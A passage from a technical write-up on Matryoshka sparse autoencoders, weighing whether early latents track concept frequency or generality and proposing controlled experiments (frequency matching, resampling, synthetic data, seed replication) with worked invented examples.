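An earlier study of GPT-2 small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), also found that the most frequent latents tracked token position. Across SAEs trained in different ways, the densest latent fired on about 40% of tokens, increasingly towards the end of the context. The second densest fired on about 35%, more towards the beginning. The third responded strongly to the first token and weakly, for no apparent reason, to many others.

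### Are dense latents in the early groups?

Researchers do not seem to have checked where dense latents fall in a Matryoshka SAE, so the claim that these latents come early is inferred from the training loss. With the bias correction, a feature present on 40% of tokens contributes $0.24m^2$ to reconstruction, about 24 times as much as an equally strong feature present on 1%. Unless dense features are very weak, the loss should favour putting them in the first group.

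Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, cannot make up most of a large first group. In the SAE whose firing rates Bussmann and colleagues reported, a token activates 22 of the first 2,304 latents on average, so fewer than 220 of them can be dense. But even 100 dense latents would account for at least 10 of the 22 active on an average token.

Dense latents could take up a much larger share of a small first group, such as the 128 latents in the SAEs released with *a bunch of matryoshka saes*. The announcement predicts that the most frequent concepts will be in this group, but its only example is a dense latent that fires, very noisily, on prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. Another hint comes from the brain study by Lepori and colleagues, where two of the first 128 latents in the SAE fire on the first token of a text.

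Gemma Scope 2 is an exception because its training penalised frequent latents. McDougall and colleagues found that an aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Sun and colleagues object to such penalties because they attribute the frequent firing to the language model. If they are right, the penalised SAE must represent position and similar signals with less frequent latents or omit those signals from its reconstruction.

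McDougall and colleagues also found that frequent latents were slightly harder to explain. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found something similar for dominant latents, which account for a large share of the total latent value on each input. They gave a language model an explanation of a latent and asked it to rank three examples by how strongly the latent fired. Guessing would give the right order 17% of the time. In Matryoshka SAEs, the model ranked the examples correctly 61.6% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.5% to 66.5% of the time for the other three quarters. Across a wider set of SAEs, the difference remained when they compared latents with similar firing frequencies.

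This is in some tension with Peter and Søgaard's finding that the innermost Matryoshka latents were the easiest to explain, but the two studies used different tests, and a dominant latent is not necessarily an early one. The difference in Zhang and Wang's results is also small, and a latent can be hard to explain because it is general, mixes concepts, or represents a quantity such as position.

### Rewarding consistency instead

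Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that existing SAEs mostly find syntax and single tokens, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. They attribute this to training that treats every token as unrelated to its neighbours. Because the meaning of a text usually changes slowly while its grammar changes from word to word, they train part of the dictionary to stay consistent between neighbouring tokens.

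Their design adds a loss to a Matryoshka SAE with about 16,000 latents and two prefixes. The first 20% of the latents are the designated high-level ones. Training uses batches of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens. If $\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}$ is the list of high-level latent values for the later token in pair $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the added loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

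plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles swapped. The loss falls when a token's high-level latents resemble those of its neighbour, and rises when they resemble those of tokens from other pairs. Without the comparison to other pairs, the high-level latents could satisfy the loss by having the same values everywhere.

The Matryoshka baseline had the same 20:80 split, number of active latents and training text, but no added loss. The comparison is therefore a fairly clean experiment, because the frequency and generality of the concepts in the text are the same for both models and only the training objective differs.

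Bhalla and colleagues trained classifiers on the latents' values for exam questions from many subjects. Classifiers using the temporal latents identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, more accurately than those using the Matryoshka latents, with little or no loss of accuracy on part of speech. The paper shows these accuracies only in plots. In the Matryoshka SAE, the first group held most of the information about part of speech. The temporal SAE spread this information about equally between its groups, and classifiers identified subjects and questions more accurately from its first group.

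They also measured how abruptly latents change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation vector. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik later trained their own temporal SAEs and repeated this measurement in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Lower values in the table mean steadier latents.

| SAE | Gemma-2-2B, first group | Gemma-2-2B, second group | Pythia-160M, first group | Pythia-160M, second group |
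|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka (Bhalla and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Temporal (Bhalla and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Temporal (Luo and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

On Gemma, the added loss turned the less steady group into the steadier one, and the retrained SAEs gave the same values. On Pythia, however, Luo and colleagues found the opposite order. They also found that the high-level latents separated exam subjects only to a limited extent, and that the two groups' signals did not clearly differ in duration. They were testing a competitor to their own design, but the disagreement makes the size of the effect uncertain.

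Further evidence comes from changes to the added loss, tested on Pythia with classifiers limited to five latents. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the added loss with a simpler one that only pulls neighbouring tokens together, accuracy fell by 0.07 for subjects and 0.10 for questions, and rose by 0.01 for part of speech. When they instead compared each token with a random earlier one, accuracy rose by 0.11 for questions but fell by 0.10 for part of speech.

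What the first group represents therefore depends on the details of the loss, since nesting alone did not make it favour meaning over grammar. But the experiment does not separate frequency from generality, because the added loss rewards a third property, persistence across tokens. A narrow topic, such as one football club, can persist for hundreds of tokens, while a general category such as noun can start or stop applying from one word to the next. Rewarding persistence may also change how often the latents fire, and the paper does not report firing frequency for each group.

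### Grammatical categories can be general

The abstraction explanation is compatible with early latents favouring grammar, because parts of speech are general categories too. "Noun" covers tens of thousands of words and, in a grammatical taxonomy, is a parent of "plural noun" and "proper noun". A first group full of parts of speech would be frequent and not semantic, but it could still be abstract.

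Some grammatical latents are general concepts and others are not. Bhalla and colleagues show the five most active Matryoshka latents on a passage that combines Latin, a genetics question and a religious text. One is labeled "the word 'the'", which is about as narrow as a concept can be. Another is for sentence endings or periods, and a third is for government and administration, which is both semantic and broad. Whether a latent is syntactic or semantic is therefore a poor guide to how many kinds of thing it covers.

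A latent can also look more grammatical than it is when judged only by the tokens on which it fires. Luo and colleagues designed an SAE in which each latent carries over part of its earlier value, at a rate learned during training. Latents with high rates fired more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions. Yet a classifier using the accumulated values of the latents with the highest rates identified the current subject nearly as well as one using latents chosen using subject labels.

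### General concepts that are rare

A concept can also be general and rare. Bhalla and colleagues provide some incidental evidence on where such concepts end up. They list the number and label of 29 latents in their Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B that they used to steer the model's output. Of these, 15 are in the first group, which ends at about number 3,277.

| Label | Latent number | Group |
|---|---|---|
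| amino acids and protein sequences | 156 | first |
| the concept of life | 619 | first |
| court case names | 1,482 | first |
| patent descriptions and technical terms | 1,989 | first |
| sensory input and perception | 11,758 | second |
| psychological concepts | 11,891 | second |
| Colorado | 15,600 | second |

Psychology is a broader category than court case names, and perception is broader than amino acids, but in both cases the narrower concept is in the earlier group. Frequency is a plausible reason, because the training text was the Pile, which includes many biomedical papers, court opinions and patents. The list has exceptions, such as the early latent for the concept of life. It is also small and lacks firing frequencies, the researchers chose it for another purpose, and the SAE may have other latents for psychology.

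A second Matryoshka SAE on the same list, from the release announced in *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, seems to show a similar pattern. Its latent for court case citations is number 1,042, in the third of five groups. Its latents for transportation methods and clothing are numbers 28,847 and 29,818, in the last group.

Backtracking, or giving up one line of reasoning to try another, may be a general concept that ordinary SAEs miss. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, point out that backtracking and cue words such as "wait" can each occur without the other. They compared an SAE trained on activation vectors averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens with two SAEs trained on single tokens, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and a temporal one. After they removed the cue words from the text, the passage-level SAE detected 66% of backtracking, and the token-level SAEs detected less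 than 5%. They do not report how common backtracking was in the training text.

The passage-level SAE also had more latents with a stable meaning that no simple surface rule could explain, 34.8% compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. The formula for reconstruction contribution may explain this difference. Suppose a word occurs once in every 100 tokens, and a topic is present throughout 1% of 100-token passages. Each feature is present on 1% of tokens, so if both have magnitude 1, each contributes 0.01 in a token-level SAE. Averaging over passages leaves the topic's contribution at 0.01, but it reduces the word's magnitude to 0.01 in every passage, so the word contributes only 0.0001. The topic then contributes 100 times as much as the word, even though it is no more general than before.

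## Which experiments would tell the two explanations apart?

Two experiments would best separate the explanations. One would compare the positions, in the latent ordering, of general and narrow concepts that are equally frequent and equally strong. The other would retrain the SAE after changing how often a concept occurs in its training data. No published study seems to have run either experiment on a Matryoshka SAE and reported the concepts' positions.

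The table lists these two experiments and two others, with what each explanation predicts.

| Experiment | Frequency explanation | Abstraction explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Match general and narrow concepts on frequency and magnitude | each comes first about half the time | the general concept usually comes first |
| Sort an ordinary SAE's latents by reconstruction contribution | the sorted list runs from general to specific about as clearly as a Matryoshka SAE does | the Matryoshka SAE shows a clearer trend |
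| Resample the data so that a narrow concept outnumbers a general one | the narrow concept moves ahead | the general concept stays ahead, or falls behind later than expected |
| Vary frequency, depth and magnitude separately in synthetic data | position depends on frequency and magnitude | parents also come before equally frequent and equally strong childless features |

Repeating any of these with different random seeds would show how much of the result is due to chance.

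### Matching concepts on frequency and magnitude

The experimenter chooses general and narrow concepts from different branches of a taxonomy before looking at any latents. They then measure how often each concept occurs in labelled text and how strong its direction is in the labelled activation vectors. The frequencies should come from the text because a latent's firing rate depends partly on its position. Finally, the experimenter pairs each general concept with a narrow one of similar frequency and strength, finds the latent that best detects each concept, and compares the two latents' prefix groups.

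A made-up example shows why this control is necessary. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents, and half of the frequent latents and 5% of the rare ones come early in the ordering, regardless of how general they are.

| | Frequent | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latents | 320 | 120 | 440 |
| General latents that are early | 160 (50%) | 6 (5%) | 166 (37.7%) |
| Narrow latents | 80 | 480 | 560 |
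| Narrow latents that are early | 40 (50%) | 24 (5%) | 64 (11.4%) |

Overall, general latents are more than three times as likely to be early as narrow ones, a gap of 26.3 percentage points. Within each frequency band, the gap is zero. The overall gap exists only because 73% of the general latents are frequent, compared with 14% of the narrow ones. A researcher who recorded only generality and position would take the overall gap as strong support for the abstraction explanation.

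Reweighting is an alternative to pairing that uses every latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used it in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, a study of how reliably a latent fires on new texts that resemble its known examples. They found that this sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with about a million. Because wide and narrow SAEs might differ in how frequent their latents are, they weighted the latents to give every SAE the same frequency distribution, and sensitivity still declined.

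In the invented example, 40% of all latents are frequent. To make 40% of both the general and the narrow latents frequent, each frequent general latent would get a weight of 0.55 and each rare one 2.2, while each frequent narrow latent would get a weight of 2.8 and each rare one 0.7. After this weighting, 23% of each type would be early.

Weighting cannot restore latents that the researcher has discarded. Tian and colleagues left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing on shortened examples. These filters removed about half of the latents in the narrowest of the SAEs above and 79% in the widest. They tested seven designs of 65,000-latent SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, and the Matryoshka SAEs lost the most latents, about 50%. Filtering on shortened examples could distort a comparison of general and narrow latents, because recognising deception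 probably takes more context than recognising a comma.

Wide frequency bands can fail to control fully for frequency. Suppose that the frequent band in the example combines very frequent latents, 70% of which are early, with moderately frequent ones, 30% of which are early, and that these rates are the same for general and narrow latents. If 200 of the 320 general latents in the band are very frequent, but only 20 of the 80 narrow ones are, then 55% of the general latents are early, compared with 40% of the narrow ones. This 15-point gap comes entirely from frequency. Narrower bands, or pairs of latents with closer frequencies, would reduce it.

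### Random groups as a control

Shuffling labels is another way to check whether a pattern depends on real concepts. Zhang and colleagues did this with families of WordNet concepts. For each family, they measured how well an SAE's decoder directions matched the shared family direction, compared with the directions of the individual members. This measure varied between families as their theory predicted. They then randomly swapped members between families, keeping family sizes the same where possible. None of 500 shuffles produced a correlation as strong as the real one for either of their two main statistics.

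The control rules out family size and arbitrary grouping as explanations, but real and shuffled families can still differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not jointly match token frequency, decoder norm (the length of a decoder direction), depth in the hierarchy and similarity of wording. As the next step, they propose a control that matches all four.

Suppose a researcher in the invented example shuffled the labels "general" and "narrow" among all 1,000 latents. The gap in position would average zero, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so the observed gap of 26.3 points would look decisive. But to test whether generality matters beyond frequency, the researcher would instead have to shuffle labels only within each frequency band. The average gap would then be 26.3 points, exactly the observed value.

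The number of kinds can also distort a measure. Zhang and colleagues first used a preregistered score based on how many members of a family shared the same strongest latent. If every member has its own latent, a family of four scores 25% and a family of ten scores 10%, so small families tend to score higher simply because they are small. They had predicted that the score's correlation with their theoretical threshold would be −0.6 or lower, but it was +0.41, which they traced to family size. An experimenter who defines generality as the number of kinds would need to check that the method for finding a concept's latent doesn't have a similar bias.

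### When matching leaves the wrong latents

Matching on frequency can also hide a difference by leaving only latents among which no difference could appear. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested whether latents that reappear across training runs are easier to interpret in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They found no difference in interpretability between the most and least stable latents after matching them on frequency, but the matching had put both sets in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable.

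They then divided latents by frequency and tested 141 from a lower-frequency band. Of the 17 stable latents, nine passed an automated interpretability test, compared with eight of the 124 unstable ones. They caution that they chose this band knowing the effect was concentrated there.

The results also depended on how the frequency bands were defined. A broader test based on known biological concepts compared stable latents with all latents of similar frequency. Between the 60th and 80th frequency percentiles, stable latents were about 1.45 times as likely to match a concept when the percentiles were calculated within each layer, but only 1.08 times as likely when they were calculated across all layers.

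A Matryoshka experiment could fail in the same way at either end of the frequency range. If matching leaves only very common concepts, nearly all of them may be in the first group, and if it leaves only rare ones, nearly all may be in the last. The two types would then look alike even if generality mattered at intermediate frequencies. The experimenter should therefore choose the frequency bands in advance and report the result for each.

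The invented SAE is also too small for a convincing result. Pairing each frequent narrow latent with a frequent general one gives at most 80 pairs, and the rare band adds at most 120. A pair is informative only if one latent is early and the other late, which happens in half of the frequent pairs and 9.5% of the rare ones. That leaves about 51 informative pairs. If the general latent came first in half of them, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 36% to 64%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 60%, the experimenter would need about 200 informative pairs.

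### Does controlling for frequency remove a real effect?

The main objection to matching concepts by frequency is that generality may put a concept first by making it frequent. The animal direction, for example, is frequent because twenty kinds of animal share it. Comparing it only with narrow concepts of the same frequency removes the advantage it got from covering all twenty.

In the invented example, the gap between general and narrow latents is the product of two differences:

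$$(0.727 - 0.143) \times (0.50 - 0.05) = 0.263$$

The first bracket is how much more likely general latents are to be frequent, and the second is how much more likely frequent latents are to be early. If general latents are frequent because they are general, all 26.3 points are an effect of generality. Matching on frequency would still show no effect, because it sets the first bracket to zero. Statisticians call the 26.3 points the total effect and the matched result the direct effect.

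The objection is correct that finding no difference between general and narrow concepts matched on frequency would not show that generality is irrelevant to position. But the abstraction explanation predicts a direct effect, in which general concepts have an advantage even over equally frequent narrow ones, and matching is the right test for that.

An auditor who knows only that a concept is general could use the overall figure, a 37.7% chance that its latent is early. But an auditor looking for deception knows that the concept is both general and rare, so the relevant figure is 5%, the same as for a rare narrow concept.

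It is also uncertain how much of the first bracket is due to generality. Commas, for example, are frequent although they are only one kind of thing. Frequency could even lead to generality, since people may invent more categories for things they talk about often. In that case, controlling for frequency would remove a misleading association instead of a real effect.

Matching on frequency also selects unusual general concepts. If a general concept with twenty kinds is only as frequent as a narrow concept, its kinds are on average a twentieth as frequent as the narrow one. Kinds this rare are less likely to get their own latents, so they are less likely to absorb cases from the general concept's latent. The result might therefore not apply to more common general concepts, such as punctuation mark.

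### Sorting an ordinary SAE

If frequency and magnitude explain the Matryoshka order, sorting an ordinary SAE's latents by their contribution to reconstruction should produce a similar trend from general to specific. To test this, an experimenter would train both SAEs on the same data with the same width and L0, divide the ordinary SAE's sorted latents at the Matryoshka prefix lengths, and compare the average generality of each group with that of the corresponding Matryoshka group.

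Peter and Søgaard came closest to this, but they did not measure generality. Adding a generality score to their comparison would not require a new kind of SAE.

However, absorption makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose the shared direction and each mark's own direction have magnitude 1 in the invented text, which has 120 punctuation marks, including 50 commas and 45 periods. Each value in the table is the number of times a latent fires multiplied by its squared magnitude.

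| Latent | Ordinary SAE with absorption | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation mark | 25 × 1 = 25 | 120 × 1 = 120 |
| Comma | 50 × 2 = 100 | 50 × 1 = 50 |
| Period | 45 × 2 = 90 | 45 × 1 = 45 |

In the ordinary SAE, the comma and period latents have absorbed the shared direction. This doubles their squared magnitude and leaves the general punctuation latent with only 25 cases. Sorting by contribution puts the punctuation latent last in the ordinary SAE and first in the Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE has the clearer trend from general to specific, as the abstraction explanation predicts, but contribution fully determines the order in both SAEs.

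The width of the ordinary SAE matters for a related reason. Peter and Søgaard found that the first 16,384 latents of a sorted SAE with 65,536 latents reconstructed activation vectors better than an SAE trained with only 16,384. But the first 16,384 latents of a sorted SAE with 32,768 did better still. They suggest that in the widest SAE, splitting had spread the importance of single features over several latents. A general concept split in this way would rank lower in the sorted list even if its total contribution had not changed.

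A fairer comparison would use ordinary SAEs that have kept their parent latents. Peng and colleagues found such SAEs at large widths when enough latents could be active at once. The experimenter could also sort the Matryoshka SAE's own latents by contribution and check whether the general ones are in earlier groups than this order would put them. This avoids comparing two dictionaries with different latents, but each latent's contribution would still depend partly on its position.

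### Changing the frequencies and retraining

Resampling the SAE's training data tests the effect of frequency directly. The experimenter changes how often the SAE sees a concept during training but does not change the language model, so the concept's direction and magnitude stay the same. If the concept's latent then moves to a different group, the change in frequency probably caused the move.

Suppose a collection of 1 million activation vectors includes 30,000 mentions of animals, spread evenly over 20 kinds, and 10,000 mentions of one football club. As in the earlier comparison of deception with a club, each vector has a shared part and a part specific to the kind, both with magnitude 1. The best single latent for animals reduces the error by 1.05 per mention, and the best one for the club reduces it by 2 per mention. The total reduction is therefore 31,500 for the animal latent and 20,000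 for the club latent, so the animal latent should come first.

The experimenter now removes animal mentions in several steps and retrains the SAE after each one. The point at which the club moves ahead distinguishes three possibilities:

- If position follows the error saved, the club should move ahead when fewer than about 19,000 animal mentions remain.
- If position follows frequency alone, this should happen below 10,000.
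- If generality has an effect of its own, animal should stay ahead for longer than the saved error predicts.

If animal still came first with 5,000 mentions, for example, that would be strong evidence for the abstraction explanation, because animal would be half as frequent as the club and would reduce error by about a quarter as much. A result between 10,000 and 19,000 mentions would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect either a small effect of generality or a preference for frequency over magnitude. Repeating the experiment with pairs of narrow concepts that differ in magnitude would help separate these two possibilities.

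Retraining only one SAE would show less. If the club moved ahead of the animal after the experimenter cut the animal mentions to 5,000, this would show that frequency matters, but generality might still have delayed the change.

The experimenter should remove activation vectors rather than words or passages, because deleting words would change the vectors of the tokens that follow them. Removing mentions of animals is safer than copying mentions of the club, since an SAE trained on many copies of the same few vectors could learn those vectors instead of the concept. The removals should reduce all 20 kinds in the same proportion, because removing whole kinds would make the concept less general as well as less frequent.

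Other concepts will still change with the one under study. Removing mentions of animals also removes some mentions of farms and vets, and possibly some plural nouns. As a control, the experimenter could remove the same number of vectors from similar passages without removing any mentions of animals.

With fixed prefixes, if the first group has 2,048 latents, the latents for animal and the club could both remain in it throughout, and their order within the group would mean nothing. The experimenter should choose concepts whose latents are likely to fall near a group boundary, or use many more groups than usual.

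The two concepts have to come from different branches, because resampling cannot make a child concept more frequent than its parent. If 11,000 of the 30,000 animals are dogs, including each dog vector ten times gives 110,000 dogs but also 129,000 animals. Removing all the animals that aren't dogs only makes the two counts equal, at 11,000 each.

### Separating the factors in synthetic data

Synthetic data would allow all three factors to vary independently. The SynthSAEBench software links them by default, but users can change the settings.

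A useful test could have 256 main features, half with children and half without, and divide each half equally among four combinations of frequency and magnitude.

| Frequency | Magnitude | Reconstruction contribution | Parents | Childless features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 | 0.16 | 32 | 32 |
| 4% | 1 | 0.04 | 32 | 32 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.04 | 32 | 32 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 32 | 32 |

Comparing the two middle rows would show whether frequency matters apart from contribution, because the features in one row are four times as frequent as those in the other but contribute the same amount. Comparing parents with childless features in the same row would show whether having children matters. With 128 latents, the first prefix could represent only half of the main features, so the experimenter could see which ones it left out.

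Hedging gives parents a slight advantage even in this design. If the parent always appears with one of four equally frequent children of the same magnitude, the best single latent reduces reconstruction error by 25% more than a latent for the parent alone. Parents could therefore come first because of hedging, without any preference for generality. Halving the children's magnitude reduces this advantage to about 6%, but also makes the children less likely to take early latents.

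The software also prevents a child from being more frequent than its parent, even if a user requests it. It divides the child's sampling probability by the parent's frequency, to compensate for the times when the parent is absent, and caps the result at 1. If the user sets the parent at 2% and a single child at 10%, the child will be present whenever the parent is, on 2% of inputs.

The actual frequencies can differ from the requested ones in less extreme cases too. Suppose the experimenter wants each of four mutually exclusive children to appear on a quarter of the parent's occurrences. The program raises each child's sampling probability to about 44% to compensate for conflicts between them, but this correction is approximate. By the formula in the paper, each child would appear on 22.5% of them. The experimenter should therefore match features on their frequencies in the generated data.

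The auxiliary loss could also affect the order. It retrains latents that have almost stopped firing, and the standard version trains them on the full dictionary's remaining error. A silent latent in the first group could then learn something rare that all the other latents had missed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso introduced a version that trains each silent latent on the remaining error of its own prefix, which left fewer silent latents. Running the test with both versions would show whether the order changes.

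Even a clear result on synthetic data would show only how the loss and the training process treat hierarchy, because a general feature in such data is just a direction that occurs together with several others. Whether language models represent abstract concepts differently from specific ones, for instance with larger magnitudes, would remain unknown.

### Repeating the experiment with different seeds

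Training the same SAE from a different random starting point can produce a very different set of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the other run. In SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% did.

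They counted two latents as counterparts only if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. An algorithm that pairs up all the latents to maximise total similarity also had to match the two with each other, both when comparing encoder directions and when comparing decoder directions. Across nine Pythia runs, on average about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These were ordinary SAEs, so the figures for Matryoshka SAEs may differ.

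The random seed affects which latents an SAE learns less when the SAE is narrow. Matching latents by decoder direction alone, Peng and colleagues found counterparts across seeds for 92% of latents in SAEs with 512 latents, 87% in those with 4,096 and 55% in those with 32,768. The first group of a Matryoshka SAE resembles a narrow SAE, so its latents may be more reproducible than those in later groups.

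Studying only latents that appear in every run would bias the comparison. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents had counterparts in all the other runs and the rarest had none, although the relation was less regular in between. The restriction would therefore remove many rare latents, including those for rare general concepts, which are the most important ones for the experiment.

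Filtering for stable latents could also remove some types of concept more than others. Jedryszek and Crook examined 17 latents that had passed their interpretability test. Seven tracked an amino acid throughout the proteins, and such a filter kept six of them. The other ten fired on an amino acid only in particular contexts, such as a zinc-binding site, and the filter kept three.

A better approach is to follow concepts instead of latents. In each run, the experimenter would find the latent that best detects each concept in labelled text and record that latent's group, or record that no latent detects the concept well enough. The results should include these failures, because it would be informative if an SAE often failed to learn rare general concepts.

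The concept may also be spread over several latents. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents that rarely reappear individually are concentrated in subspaces that do reappear, so different runs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. To allow for this, the experimenter could train a classifier on all the latents in each prefix and record the shortest prefix from which it recognises the concept. This method would not always help, because Jedryszek and Crook looked for shared subspaces behind five of their unstable latents and found no evidence of them.

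Running more seeds does not make up for testing too few concepts. Suppose an experimenter tests 50 matched pairs in ten runs, each with a different seed. Treating the 500 results as independent would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But if each pair came out in the same order in every run, the other nine runs would add no information about whether the result generalizes to other pairs, and the true margin would be about 14 points.

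The resampling experiment needs a baseline from runs that differ only in their seed. If animal and the club change places in 20% of those runs, a single reversal after resampling is weak evidence. The experimenter would need several runs at each frequency, and reversals would have to become clearly more common as the number of animal mentions falls.
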